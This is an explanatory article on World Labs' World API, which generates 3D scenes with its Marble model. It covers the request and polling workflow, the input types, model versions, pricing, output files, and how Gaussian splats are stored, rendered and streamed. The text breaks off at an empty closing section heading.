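# The World API: World Labs' public interface for generating 3D worlds

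## What is the World API, and when did it launch?

The World API is a paid web service that lets computer programs request 3D scenes and receive them as files. A program sends a written description, one or more pictures, a panorama or a video, and the service returns a scene, such as a kitchen or a castle courtyard, that a viewer can move around in. World Labs, an AI company in San Francisco, built the service on Marble, its model for generating 3D scenes, and launched it on January 21, 2026, according to the date on its announcement, *Announcing the World API* (2026).

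The World API is easy to confuse with a separate product, the developer API that World Labs released in November 2026 for Atlas, a newer model. World Labs' *Research & Insights*, the company's dated list of posts, lists the World API under January 21, 2026, and the release of Atlas, with its "developer APIs", under November 12, 2026, a year to the day after Marble opened to the public. The "API" menu entry on the company's website also leads to different products depending on the page. On World Labs' *Marble* (2025), the post announcing the app's public opening, it leads to the World API's platform, while on World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), a technical account of the newer model, it leads to the Atlas developer pages.

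### Some terms

An API, or application programming interface, is an agreed set of messages through which one program uses another. For example, when an online shop quotes a delivery charge, its software may send the parcel's weight and destination to a courier's API and receive a price in reply. The shop's programmers don't need to know how the courier calculates the price. Some companies restrict their APIs to their own staff or chosen partners, but the World API is public. According to World Labs' *Quickstart*, a developer signs in with a Marble account, buys credits and creates a key, the secret code that identifies a customer's requests.

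"World model" is a looser term. Broadly, it means an AI model that represents how an environment looks or behaves, so that people or programs can view it, simulate it or plan in it. Machine learning researchers have mostly used the term for systems that predict how an environment will change, especially in response to an action, so that a robot can test a move in the model before trying it for real. World Labs uses the term more broadly. In its post on Marble's public release, the company wrote that world models should reconstruct, generate and simulate 3D worlds, and should let both people and software agents interact with them. Marble generates static scenes, and not everyone agrees that this makes it a world model.

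A finished world arrives as several files. One is a panorama, a single image covering the full sphere around one point and stored as a rectangle twice as wide as it is high, much as a flat map stores the globe. A viewer can turn around inside a panorama but cannot move from that point. To allow movement, the service supplies Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids. A scene often has hundreds of thousands of them, and they blend on the screen into a picture of the scene from wherever the viewer has moved. Splats have no hard surface, so a game character would fall through a floor made only of them. The solid floor comes from a mesh, a surface of connected triangles that is the usual form of 3D objects in games and simulators.

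A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in repeated steps until the image fits the request. World Labs describes Atlas as a diffusion model that produces a scene one view at a time, with each view depending on the earlier ones.

### The company

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, started World Labs in 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. Li was already famous for ImageNet, a very large image collection that helped produce the first programs able to identify objects reliably, and had led AI at Google Cloud from 2017 to 2018, according to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024). The other three came from computer vision and graphics. In *What's In a World?*, Casado and Wang (2024) recount that Johnson earned his doctorate in Li's laboratory and later became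 a professor at the University of Michigan. Mildenhall created neural radiance fields, a technique that learns a scene from photographs and then draws it from new angles, and Lassner worked on Pulsar, a forerunner of Gaussian splatting. Casado and Wang were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had just invested in World Labs, so their praise should be treated with some caution. Given the founders' backgrounds, it is unsurprising that the company chose to store its worlds as 3D scenes while others were generating video.

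World Labs worked out of public view for most of its first year. It existed by early January 2024, according to Michael Rubloff, who edits a news site on this branch of graphics. In *World Labs Announced*, Rubloff recalls that a leak that July put the company's funding above $100 million and its valuation above $1 billion. World Labs announced its plans on September 13, 2024. Reuters reported that it had 20 employees at the time and had raised $230 million in a round led jointly by Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures. The investment arms of the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia also took part.

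On February 18, 2026, four weeks after the API's launch, World Labs announced another $1 billion in funding from investors that included AMD, Nvidia and the design-software maker Autodesk. Autodesk invested $200 million and became an adviser to World Labs, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). World Labs disclosed no valuation on either occasion. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026) puts earlier funding at about $230 million, which brings the total to roughly $1.23 billion before World Labs became part of AMD later that year.

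World Labs calls its aim "spatial intelligence", by which Li means the ability to reason about how the three-dimensional world works. In a 2024 launch post, quoted in PYMNTS's *World Labs Raises $230 Million to Build Spatially Intelligent AI*, the company promised to lift AI "from the 2D plane of pixels to full 3D worlds". Li told Reuters that image and video generators learn what pictures look like without learning enough about how the things in them fit together in space, which is why they produced hands with the wrong number of fingers. She argued that a model with a sense of 3D structure would avoid such errors and lead to broader reasoning. The step to broader reasoning is a large research bet, but the World API doesn't depend on it, because a film-maker who wants a set to walk through needs only a good scene.

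### From first demonstration to API

On December 2, 2024, World Labs showed its first results, which were scenes, each made from a single image, that visitors could explore in a web browser. The company said at the time that it worked in 3D because most generative tools make flat images or videos, and 3D "improves control and consistency" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *'Something Previously Impossible'*). The Decoder's *AI startup creates walkable 3D worlds from single photos, with limitations* reported that the demonstration also had "significant technical constraints".

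Marble appeared under that name on September 16, 2025, as a preview for a limited group of users. World Labs wrote in *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025) that it turned an image or a text prompt into a world that users could explore without a time limit and with "no morphing, no inconsistency". Most of these worlds were about the size of a room, though users could join several together. The company said the model made surroundings and did not focus on single central objects such as people or pets. Users could already export their worlds as Gaussian splats and put them into other software. One user, whom the company identifies only as S. N., was doing so by hand for a game project and looking forward to the day when "their API opens up".

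The public version of Marble followed on November 12, 2025. It accepted multiple images, video and rough 3D layouts as well as single images and text, which gave users more control. For example, the model has to make up everything behind the camera when it is given one photograph of a room, but only has to join the two views when it is given photographs of the front and back. Users could now also edit, extend and combine worlds, and export them as meshes and videos. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs launches Marble, a commercial world model for generating entire virtual* (2025) distinguished Marble from many rival world models, and from World Labs' own Real-Time Frame Model, because Marble's worlds last and users can download them. The Real-Time Frame Model, a research preview from October 2025, generates video as the user interacts with it.

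Ten weeks after the public app came the World API.

### What World Labs announced

In its launch announcement, World Labs says the World API accepts text, a single image, a set of images, a 360-degree panorama or a video. It doesn't mention the rough 3D layouts that the app accepts. The API produces a navigable 3D world that a developer can show in a browser, export to other tools or load into robot simulators such as Isaac Sim, MuJoCo and RoboSuite. World Labs also names organisations that were using the service or working with it, including the film platform Escape.ai, the architecture tool Fenestra and the robotics collaborator Lightwheel. The company's promise that developers would need "no proprietary tooling" fits the documentation, where the examples are ordinary web requests in common programming languages.

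Other claims in the announcement lack evidence. World Labs wrote that the API opens up work that was previously "slow, expensive, or out of reach", and that building simulation environments by hand is slow and costly. Both claims are plausible, but the company gave no price in the announcement and did not compare a job done with the API to the same job done by hand. Readers could not tell from it how much they would save, or whether the time spent repairing a flawed scene would cancel out the savings.

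World Labs described environments for robots as "physically plausible", which is a stronger claim than it may seem. A scene can look right from every angle and still have a doorway at the wrong scale or a table top that dips in the middle. A film-maker may never notice these errors, but a robot trained in that scene could learn to reach for the wrong height. World Labs reported no measurements of size, shape or physical behaviour alongside the phrase, and it described its work with Lightwheel without giving results.

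World Labs' own pages disagree on how long it takes to generate a world, and minutes is the safer estimate for planning. In its announcement, the company says designers can turn early ideas into explorable environments "in seconds", and a testimonial from SHoP Architects uses the same phrase. Its developer instructions give a wait of about five minutes for an example that uses the model version Marble 1.1. According to World Labs, the image-making service OpenArt, which built a feature on the API, offers its users a world "within minutes".

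Press coverage did little to test these claims. In *World Labs Introduces World API for Marble*, Rubloff repeated the company's examples and its case for robotics, and added his own prediction that creators and businesses would move to Gaussian splatting.

### What an API adds to an app

Before January 2026, people could already make worlds in the Marble app by signing in and typing a prompt or uploading a picture. The API also let software request them. The app's subscriptions suited individual use. SiliconANGLE reported that at the app's public launch, a free account came with four generations, a $20 monthly plan with 12, a $35 plan with 25 and commercial rights, and a $95 plan with 75. A world on the $95 plan cost about $1.27 if the subscriber used the whole allowance. Seventy-five worlds a month is plenty for one designer but far too few for a company whose website has thousands of visitors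 who each want a different room.

With the API, that company's software requests a world whenever a visitor needs one, and the company pays according to use. The visitor can stay on the company's site and may never hear of Marble. The company also does not have to guess in advance which places its customers will want and pay artists to build them. Rubloff described this as a shift from a tool for creating worlds to an "infrastructure layer" for applications that need them.

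A robotics team could also write a short program that requests two hundred different kitchens overnight and loads each into a simulator, with nobody at a screen. World Labs had this sort of use in mind when it wrote of evaluating robots across many environments instead of a few carefully reconstructed ones. However, while someone who makes a world in the app sees at once if a wall is missing and can try again, an unattended program will accept a kitchen without a wall unless its developer has written a check for missing walls.

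## What happens between a request and a finished world?

Generating a world takes several minutes, so the World API takes the request in one exchange of messages and delivers the world in another. World Labs demonstrates this with a request for "A mystical forest with glowing mushrooms".

### The forest, from request to delivery

The developer's program sends the request to an address ending in worlds:generate. This request and every later one include the API key, so that World Labs knows whose account to charge. The request contains a title ("Mystical Forest"), the name of a model (marble-1.1) and the description. Only the description is required, according to *Generate a world*, World Labs' reference page for this call. The title is a label of up to 64 characters and doesn't affect the scene.

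The API first returns an operation, which is a record of the running job, instead of the forest. The operation includes an identification number, the time the job started and the time the record expires, which is an hour later in the example. The "done" field is false, and the fields for an error message and a result are empty.

The program then checks the operation at intervals, which is called polling. While the job runs, "done" stays false, and each reply shows that work is in progress and gives the new world's ID. After about five minutes, "done" changes to true, and the reply includes links to the panorama, splat files and collider mesh, along with a thumbnail and a written description of the scene. Some details in this reply may be blank, including the name of the model. A program that needs the complete record can request the world by its ID. The ID is worth saving in any case because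 the operation expires.

When "done" is true, the job has stopped, but it may not have produced a world. World Labs' *Errors and troubleshooting* explains that a request can fail minutes after the service accepts it, and the operation then has "done" set to true and an error message in place of a world. A program that checks only "done" will try to open files that don't exist. Other requests fail immediately, for example because the message is malformed, the prompt breaks the content policy or the company's servers cannot open a picture's web address. A badly made world, such as the kitchen without a wall, still counts as a success, so none of these checks will detect it.

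### Why the job runs in the background

A browser loading an ordinary web page keeps a connection open until the page arrives, which works well when the wait is a second or two. Over five minutes, a phone may lose its signal or the user may close the tab, and many servers cut off connections that stay silent too long. With an operation number, the program can disconnect, do other work and come back for the result.

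It can also have several worlds in progress at once, because the limits in World Labs' *Rate limits* apply to how often a customer starts a job, not to how many jobs are running. Polling is free, but sending the original request again starts a second world, so a program that is still waiting should check the existing operation instead.

### First a panorama, then a 3D world

World Labs bills the forest as two steps, though the developer sees a single job. According to World Labs' *Pricing*, the service converts a panorama into a 3D world, and generates the panorama first if the customer has not supplied one. For a text request, it charges 80 credits for the panorama and 1,500 for the world. World Labs says it sets these charges largely by the computing power each step needs, so the second step, at about 95% of the bill, probably needs much more than the first. World Labs' *World generation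 examples* confirms that the panorama comes first for both text and single pictures.

World Labs also publishes estimated times for the Marble app. A panorama takes about 30 seconds from text or one image and about two minutes from several images or a video, while a world takes about five minutes from any input. It is unclear whether the five minutes include the panorama. If they don't, a world made from a video takes about seven minutes, and a program with a six-minute timeout would stop waiting before the world was finished.

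The two stages fill in different details. For the forest, the first stage starts from six words, so it has to make up the kind of trees, where the mushrooms grow, the light, the canopy overhead and whatever is behind the viewer. This stage settles everything visible from one point.

But a panorama doesn't record distance, so a small mushroom close by and a giant one far away can cover the same patch of the image. The second stage has to determine how far away each thing is, then fill in whatever comes into view when the viewer steps to the side, such as the backs of the trunks and the ground behind a fallen log.

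Photographing a real place in every direction removes the first kind of invention but not the second. A 360-degree camera on one side of a kitchen island cannot record the other side, so the finished world might have cupboard doors where the real kitchen has a dishwasher. This is an error if the user wants a copy of that particular kitchen, but not if they only want a pleasant one. The returned files don't mark which surfaces the camera recorded and which Marble invented.

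Every world comes with its panorama, including the cheap worlds from the draft model, according to World Labs' *Frequently asked questions*. A developer could therefore make a draft, inspect its panorama, correct it in an image editor and submit the corrected version to a full model. This would cost 150 credits, or 12 cents, more than going straight from text to a full world, but it would let the developer catch a bad composition before the expensive stage.

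### What each kind of input fixes

The inputs differ mainly in how much of the panorama they determine in advance. Most of the size limits below come from *Prompt guides*, which World Labs wrote for the Marble app.

#### Text

A text prompt can have up to 2,000 characters and should describe a location. It sets the subject and style, but Marble determines almost all of the layout. Even a request for a sofa to the left of a fireplace gives no distances or sizes.

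Marble may not work from the developer's own words, either. In the forest example, the record of the finished world contains a prompt that begins "The scene is a fantastical forest", which the developer never wrote. World Labs calls this recaptioning. Its software can rewrite a text prompt, and it writes a description for any picture or video that arrives without one. A fuller description presumably helps when the request is only six words long, but a developer who changes one adjective to see its effect may be comparing two rewritten prompts that differ in many places. The disable_recaption setting makes the service use the original text unchanged.

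#### A single image

An ordinary photograph or drawing sets the view in one direction, and Marble generates the rest of the scene around it. The file can be up to 20 MB, and World Labs recommends about 1,024 pixels on the longer side. Developers can provide the image's URL, upload the file beforehand or include the image data in the request.

The choice of picture matters more than its resolution. World Labs' *Image prompt tips* recommends pictures with visible floors, walls or ground and with objects at several distances, which help show the shape of the space. Close-ups, logos and abstract images show little of it. If the picture has a border, flat patches of it can appear in the 3D world. Marble handles people and animals poorly, so a photograph of a crowded street is a bad starting point even if the street itself is clearly visible.

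#### Several images

A developer can submit up to four images and give each one an angle: 0 degrees for the front, 90 for the right, 180 for the back and 270 for the left. The angles are measured from whichever direction the developer chooses as the front, not from north. The images can come from different places. World Labs' *Multi image prompt*, a guide to the app, recommends this method for connecting different environments, so a beach could be opposite a library.

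The API has a reconstruction mode for copying a real room, which accepts up to eight images. It appears to match the app's Auto Layout feature, which has the same limit and automatically determines how the pictures fit together. Auto Layout needs pictures of one space, all with the same shape and resolution. It works best when the pictures face different directions from nearly the same spot, with some overlap.

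The result is only partly a reconstruction. World Labs warns that anything the cameras never saw, such as the space behind a closed door or up a staircase, is "generated plausibly" and won't match the real floor plan. An estate agent who used this mode for a whole house could show buyers a bedroom that doesn't exist. For a house, the company advises generating each walled-off room separately and joining the rooms in the app.

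#### A panorama

A panorama gives the developer the most control because it replaces the first stage. It must be exactly twice as wide as it is tall, and World Labs recommends a width of 2,560 pixels. According to World Labs' *Pano prompt tips*, phone panoramas often fail because they leave out part of the sky and ground, and mismatched left and right edges can leave a visible seam in the world. Each world can have only one panorama, so someone who photographs a large space from two positions has to generate two worlds and join them in the Marble app.

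The service also has to recognise the picture as a panorama. It checks automatically by default, but a developer can instead set the `is_pano` option to true for a panorama or false for another wide picture with the same proportions. Without the false setting, a website banner, for example, can be mistaken for a panorama and wrapped around the viewer.

#### Video

The app's guide gives video limits of 30 seconds and 100 MB. The API's size limit rose to 100 MB on January 29, 2026, eight days after launch, according to World Labs' *Release notes*. World Labs' pages give different lists of accepted formats, but every list includes MP4 and MOV.

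World Labs' *Video prompt tips* tells users to film a space where nothing moves, in one take, turning the camera through 180 to 360 degrees. Zoom and exposure should stay fixed because changing either disrupts depth estimation. Shaky footage produces "smeared or noisy geometry", meaning misshapen objects in the generated world.

World Labs writes that video conveys depth better than a single image because it provides several perspectives. In any video, when the camera moves sideways, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones. But the price list includes a charge for making a panorama from a video, and a panorama has only one viewpoint. World Labs doesn't explain whether the second stage also uses the original frames. If it uses only the panorama, it loses much of the video's depth information. The advice to turn the camera is consistent with either possibility.

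### Colouring a depth panorama

The World Labs API specification includes a separate call, pano:depth_to_rgb, that gives developers a partial substitute for the app's rough 3D layouts. It takes a description of how the place should look and a depth panorama, an image in which each point records a distance instead of a colour. It returns an ordinary coloured panorama, which the developer can submit to worlds:generate.

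Suppose a developer wants a kitchen with a table exactly in the middle. The developer builds the room from plain blocks in 3D software, exports the distances from one point to the visible surfaces, and asks for blue tiles and pale stone counters. The same blocks with a different description could become a ship's galley. EXR files can hold the distances directly, but PNG files store them as values between 0 and 1, so the developer must also supply the shortest and longest distances, which are 0.1 and 100 in World Labs' example.

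This control is looser than it sounds. The specification describes the new textures as matching the geometry in one place and as "loosely" adhering to it in another. The call also returns only a coloured picture, and the request for a world has no field for a depth map. The second stage therefore seems to estimate the distances again from the picture, so the table could end up nearer or farther than the developer placed it.

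Two of the three sample descriptions for this call begin with "The scene is" and end with "The 360 scene is faultless". The rewritten forest prompt also begins with "The scene is". World Labs doesn't explain the wording, but Marble may work best with descriptions in a set form, perhaps because its training captions had that form.

### Repeating a result with a seed

Image generators usually start from random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A seed is a whole number that fixes those random numbers. The World API accepts any seed from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and a developer who doesn't choose one can expect a different result from each request.

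In principle, reusing a seed with the same input and model should reproduce the result. World Labs says the seed for depth panoramas makes generation reproducible, but doesn't say this about the seed for worlds. Recaptioning might also produce a different description on the second attempt. A developer who needs repeatable scenes, say to test two versions of a robot in the same kitchen, would do better to save the first world's files than to rely on generating it again.

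### The four versions of Marble

The World API offers four models, which all accept the same kinds of input. The uses in the table follow World Labs' descriptions, and the older names come from World Labs' *Models* and the API specification.

| Model | Name in a request | Older name | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble 1.0 Draft | marble-1.0-draft | Marble 0.1-mini | Quick tests of ideas and prompts |
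| Marble 1.0 | marble-1.0 | Marble 0.1-plus | Continuing earlier work |
| Marble 1.1 | marble-1.1 | None | Most new worlds; the default |
| Marble 1.1 Plus | marble-1.1-plus | Marble 1.1-plus | The largest scenes |

The draft model takes about 20 seconds in the app, compared with about five minutes for a full world, and its 3D stage costs a tenth as much. This makes it suitable for testing many prompts before paying for a full world.

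World Labs released Marble 1.1 and 1.1 Plus on April 2, 2026. It kept its two existing models and renamed them 1.0 and 1.0 Draft. The API still accepts the older names for now, including the misleading "Marble 0.1-plus", which refers to the standard 1.0 model and not an early form of 1.1 Plus. World Labs at first kept 1.0 as the default so that existing programs would work as before, but warned that it would later switch to 1.1. The current specification lists 1.1 as the default, so a program that never named a model may have started to produce different worlds without any change to its code.

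World Labs says that Marble 1.1 has better quality than 1.0 at the same price, but its description of the models includes no measurements. Rubloff explains in *World Labs Releases Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus* that earlier models filled a fixed amount of space, and users who wanted more had to extend the world by hand. Marble 1.1 Plus can enlarge the scene in a single pass by adding up to five blocks of space, which World Labs calls "dynamic cubes". The company doesn't give their dimensions. Scenario, a service that offers the model, recommends 1.1 Plus for landscapes and towns in its help page *Marble by World Labs*, which uses a desert canyon as an example.

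The developer cannot order a particular number of blocks, because the system decides during generation. World Labs' billing figures up to June 25, 2026, show that for every type of input, the median cost of a successful 1.1 Plus request was the price with no added blocks, so at least half of these worlds gained no extra space. At least a quarter of the worlds made from images or video had all five extra blocks. The model seems to add no space to most scenes and enlarge many of the rest as far as it can. A developer who chooses it for a small bathroom will probably get a standard-sized world at the standard price, but one who needs every scene to be large cannot count on getting the extra space.

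### What World Labs has not published

The documentation sets out the steps from request to world, but neither it nor the launch posts for Marble and the World API describe the architecture of Marble's neural network or the data World Labs used to train it. When the preview came out in September 2025, TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models with new Marble model* (2025) reported that World Labs had not disclosed the architecture, and pointed to the export of Gaussian splats as the main clue. Latent Space's *After LLMs*, the notes to a podcast interview with Li and Johnson, likewise describes Marble as a generative model that makes scenes out of splats, but many different networks could produce that output. World Labs has described the general design of Atlas, but Atlas is a separate model, so Marble's design can't be inferred from it.

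World Labs has not published the model's architecture, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the second stage uses only the panorama or also the customer's original pictures. This matters to anyone deciding whether to buy a panoramic camera. The training data, also unpublished, would help to predict failures. For example, a model trained mostly on tidy, computer-generated rooms might do badly with a cluttered workshop, but customers can only find this out by trying.

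### A published system that takes a similar route

Other researchers have described in detail how to turn a panorama into a 3D world. Their systems are useful for comparison but are not evidence of how Marble works. *HY-World 2.0* (2026), from the Hunyuan group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes a system that converts text or a single image into a scene made of Gaussian splats.

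Tencent's system also starts by generating a panorama. Tencent trained the panorama generator on real panoramas and on scenes from Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, after removing images with bad seams or visible camera equipment. The system then divides the panorama into 42 views, estimates the distances in each and combines them into a cloud of 3D points. Other programs identify the main objects and map the ground a camera could travel over.

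The system then plans up to 35 camera paths. Most leave the centre of the panorama to look at the scene from new positions. Some circle large objects, while others head for places where the first estimate has gaps. A model derived from video generation makes pictures of what a camera would see along each path, using a memory of the scene to keep the pictures consistent. It has to invent surfaces that the panorama doesn't show, such as the back of a sofa. Finally, the system reconstructs the 3D scene from all these pictures and fits the splats to them.

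*Pano2World* (Li, Jia and Shi, 2026), from the Chinese property company Ke Holdings, describes a different way to turn a panorama into splats, for indoor scenes. The system first makes a rough set of splats from the panorama and uses them to draw crude panoramas from nearby positions. A diffusion model then generates finished versions of all these nearby views together. Another component converts the model's internal data for those views directly into the final splats, because turning the data into ordinary pictures first would lose information. Marble's published steps are compatible with both methods, but it may use neither.

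## What does the developer get back, and how is it drawn?

When a request succeeds, the developer receives links to a set of files, a short description and two numbers. In World Labs' example, the mushroom forest has these parts:

| Part | Form | Typical size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution splats | SPZ file | About 2 million splats | The most detailed view |
| Medium splats | SPZ file | About 500,000 splats | Less powerful devices |
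| Small splats | SPZ file | About 100,000 splats | Phones and quick previews |
| Collider mesh | GLB file | 100,000 to 200,000 triangles | Solid surfaces for a game or simulator |
| Panorama | Image | 2,560 by 1,280 pixels | Checking the scene, or a backdrop |
| Thumbnail | Image | Small | Menus and galleries |
| Caption | Text | A few sentences | Search and labelling |
| Scale and ground values | Two numbers | n/a | Converting the scene to metres |

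The figures for the full splats, the mesh and the panorama come from World Labs' specifications for exports from the Marble app. All three splat files show the same forest. World Labs says in *Exporting from Marble* that it optimised the smaller files to look as much like the larger ones as possible, so a website could send the smallest to phones and the largest to desktop computers. The reply also links to the world's page on the Marble site, where the developer can look around the world before writing any viewing software.

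### What a splat consists of

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the modern form of Gaussian splatting. Kerbl and colleagues wanted to photograph a place and then show it from new positions fast enough for someone to move around in it. The best earlier method, Mip-NeRF360, stored the scene in a neural network, which a computer had to run at many points along the line of sight through every pixel. Training on a scene took about 48 hours, and drawing one frame took ten seconds or more. They replaced the network with a list of one to five million splats. On the same scenes, their method reached similar image quality after about 40 minutes of fitting and drew 134 frames a second.

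Each splat has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour. The position is the splat's centre, given as three coordinates. The shape is a covariance matrix, written Σ, which is a three-by-three grid of numbers that sets how far the splat spreads in each direction. A splat has no sharp edge. It fades with distance from the centre according to this formula, where x is the displacement from the centre:

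G(x) = exp(−½ xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

At the centre, G is 1. It falls to about 0.61 one standard deviation away and to about 0.14 at two.

Many three-by-three grids don't describe any possible ellipsoid, and a computer that adjusts the nine numbers in small steps can easily land on one of these. Kerbl and colleagues therefore stored three lengths and a rotation for each splat, and calculated the matrix from them:

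Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ

S holds the lengths and R holds the rotation. A splat for a patch of table top might have lengths of 10 cm, 10 cm and 0.5 cm, and a rotation that lays it flat. A few large, flat splats can cover a plain wall, but a fern needs many small ones.

Opacity runs from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid. The colour can change with the viewing direction. Spherical harmonic coefficients describe this change, so the highlight on a copper pan can move across the metal as the viewer walks past.

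To fit splats to photographs, the method draws the scene from each camera's position, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts every splat slightly to reduce the difference. It also copies small splats where detail is missing, splits large ones that cover too much detail, and deletes any that have become almost transparent. Marble has no photographs of the mushroom forest to fit, and World Labs hasn't explained how Marble produces its splats. The files hold the same kinds of properties, though, so other Gaussian splat software can draw them.

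### From splats to one pixel

To draw a frame, the software first flattens each ellipsoid into an ellipse on the screen. Kerbl and colleagues calculate the ellipse's shape like this:

Σ′ = J W Σ Wᵀ Jᵀ

W converts the scene to coordinates based on the camera's position and direction, and J approximates the effect of perspective around the splat. Deleting the third row and column of Σ′ leaves a two-by-two matrix that gives the ellipse's width, height and tilt. When the viewer is twice as far away, the ellipse is about half as wide.

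A pixel usually lies under many ellipses. For each one, the software multiplies the splat's stored opacity by the ellipse's value at that pixel to get an effective opacity, α. A splat with a stored opacity of 0.8 has an α of 0.8 at its centre and about 0.49 one standard deviation away. The software then sorts the splats by distance and adds up their colours, c, from front to back:

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

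Each splat adds its colour, multiplied by its opacity and by the share of light that gets through all the splats in front of it.

Suppose three splats cover a pixel. From front to back, their effective opacities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and their brightnesses are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The front splat adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and lets half the light through. The middle splat adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 and leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the light. The back splat adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048. The total is 0.598, a fairly light grey. For a colour picture, the software does the same sum for red, green and blue.

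The order strongly affects the result. From the opposite side, the dark splat is in front, and the same three opacities and brightnesses give only 0.254, so the software has to re-sort the splats as the viewer moves. Kerbl and colleagues save time by sorting once per frame instead of once per pixel, and by skipping the remaining splats once a pixel is nearly opaque. Sorting whole splats can put overlapping ones in slightly the wrong order at some pixels, but the researchers saw no errors in their finished scenes.

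World Labs' browser software, Spark, paints from back to front (World Labs, *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web*, 2026), which gives the same answer. Over a black background, the back splat produces 0.16. Painting the middle splat over it gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.296, and painting the front splat over that gives 0.45 + 0.148 = 0.598.

Spark also sorts the splats from all displayed scenes in a single list. If it sorted each scene separately, a generated garden joined to a generated house would appear on top of the house, even where a wall should hide the garden.

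### SPZ and PLY files

PLY, the original format for Gaussian splats, stores every property as an uncompressed 32-bit number. SPZ, which Niantic released as open source in 2024, uses fewer bits. Niantic Labs' *spz* documents version 2 of the format, in which each coordinate takes 24 bits and each length, opacity and colour value takes 8. A splat with a single fixed colour takes 19 bytes, and the fullest set of spherical harmonics that version 2 allows adds another 45. SPZ also groups similar values, with all the positions first and the opacities later, and compresses the result with gzip, a common method for shrinking files.

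According to World Labs, ten million splats with full colour data take up to 2.3 GB in PLY and 200 to 250 MB in SPZ. At that rate, a Marble world of two million splats would take up to 460 MB in PLY and 40 to 50 MB in SPZ. Over a 50-megabit connection, the SPZ file would download in about seven seconds and the PLY file in over a minute.

SPZ loses some precision to save space, though Niantic reports minimal visual differences. More software can open PLY files. Developers request a PLY file through a separate export call, which usually returns a download link straight away, as World Labs' *Export a world* describes. The service converts the SPZ version to make this larger file, so it can't restore the precision already lost.

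SPZ also has compatibility problems. Version 4 compresses each kind of property separately so that several processor cores can share the work. Niantic Spatial's *SPZ 4 is here* reports that, in one test, this cut the time to compress 34 million splats from 3 minutes 26 seconds to 1 minute 8 seconds. But older programs cannot open version 4 files. The Marble app has exported version 2 by default since December 2025, according to World Labs' release notes. If a developer edits one of these files and saves it with Niantic's current library, the result will be version 4 by default, and an older viewer that opened the original will not be able to open the edited copy.

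### How Spark 2.0 streams large scenes

Most modern devices can draw a single Marble world, since World Labs says they can smoothly draw between one and five million splats. Larger environments are harder to draw, and those in Starspeed, a browser game made partly with Marble, have more than 100 million splats. SPZ is also awkward to stream because it stores each property in a separate block. A browser that has received half the file may have the position of every splat but none of the colours, so it has to wait for the rest.

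Spark 2.0, which World Labs released in April 2026, draws distant parts of a scene with fewer splats. This requires a tree of splats prepared in advance, with all the original splats at the bottom. Preparation software merges neighbouring splats into larger ones with roughly their combined shape and colour, and repeats this until a single splat represents the whole scene.

When someone views the scene, Spark starts from that single splat and repeatedly replaces the splat that looks largest on screen with the smaller ones beneath it. It stops when every remaining splat is either an original or smaller than a pixel, or when another replacement would create more splats than the device can handle. A distant pine might therefore appear as a few green blobs that break up into branches and needles as the viewer approaches. Spark can also use more splats for the centre of the view than for the edges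 or the area behind the viewer.

World Labs created a third file format, RAD, to deliver such a tree piece by piece. A RAD file holds the tree in chunks of about 64,000 splats, and an index at the start lets the browser request them in any order. The first chunk has the largest splats, so a blurred version of the whole scene appears almost at once. The browser then fetches the chunks that would most improve the current view. Spark reserves graphics memory for 16 million splats and discards less useful chunks when it is full, so the full scene can be far larger than the device's memory.

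The finished-world record doesn't include a RAD file. A developer can convert the SPZ file to RAD with Spark's command-line tool and host the result. Spark can also build the tree in the visitor's browser, which makes the scene easier to draw but doesn't shorten the initial wait, because the browser must first download the entire SPZ file.

### Why a game also needs a mesh

In a tutorial, NVIDIA loads a kitchen generated by Marble into Isaac Sim, its robot simulator. With only the splats loaded, a test cube rests on a floor the user added by hand but passes through the kitchen itself. The user then imports the collider mesh, aligns it with the splats, turns on collisions and makes the mesh invisible. The viewer still sees only the splats, but objects now stop at the kitchen counter.

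The picture and the collisions come from different files, so they may not match. The collider is coarse and might, for instance, fill the gap between two chair legs, so that a ball rolled between them would bounce off what looks like empty space. Developers can replace the collider where this matters. The Collider Builder in World Labs' *Interactive World Examples* lets them draw boxes, spheres and cylinders over a splat scene and export those as the solid surfaces.

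The collider is not meant to be seen. For a visible surface made of triangles, World Labs offers a high-quality mesh as a separate paid export. World Labs' *Mesh export* gives a typical size of 100 to 200 MB for a textured version, compared with 3 to 4 MB for a collider, and a wait of up to an hour. One version has about 600,000 triangles with images wrapped over them, and the other has about a million triangles with a colour at each corner. Through the API, the export runs as a background job, which the program polls as it does for a new world.

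This mesh is useful for software that can't draw splats, but it usually looks worse than they do. World Labs derives the mesh from the world and calls the splats Marble's "highest-fidelity representation". The company warns that the mesh can have holes, lumps and stray floating pieces, especially around thin objects, glass, reflections and sky. A window is hard to represent as a mesh because a mesh needs a surface at a definite position, while splats can blend the glass with the garden behind it.

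Some researchers are trying to do without the second file. *MeshSplatting* (2025) builds scenes directly from solid triangles, which are used for both the picture and the collisions. The researchers loaded one of these scenes into Unity, a widely used game engine, and ran physics on it without further processing. Another approach simulates the splats themselves as particles. *GaussianFluent* (2026) traces this to an earlier system, PhysGaussian, which attaches physical properties to the splats before simulating them. Marble's files don't include those properties.

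### Turning scene units into metres

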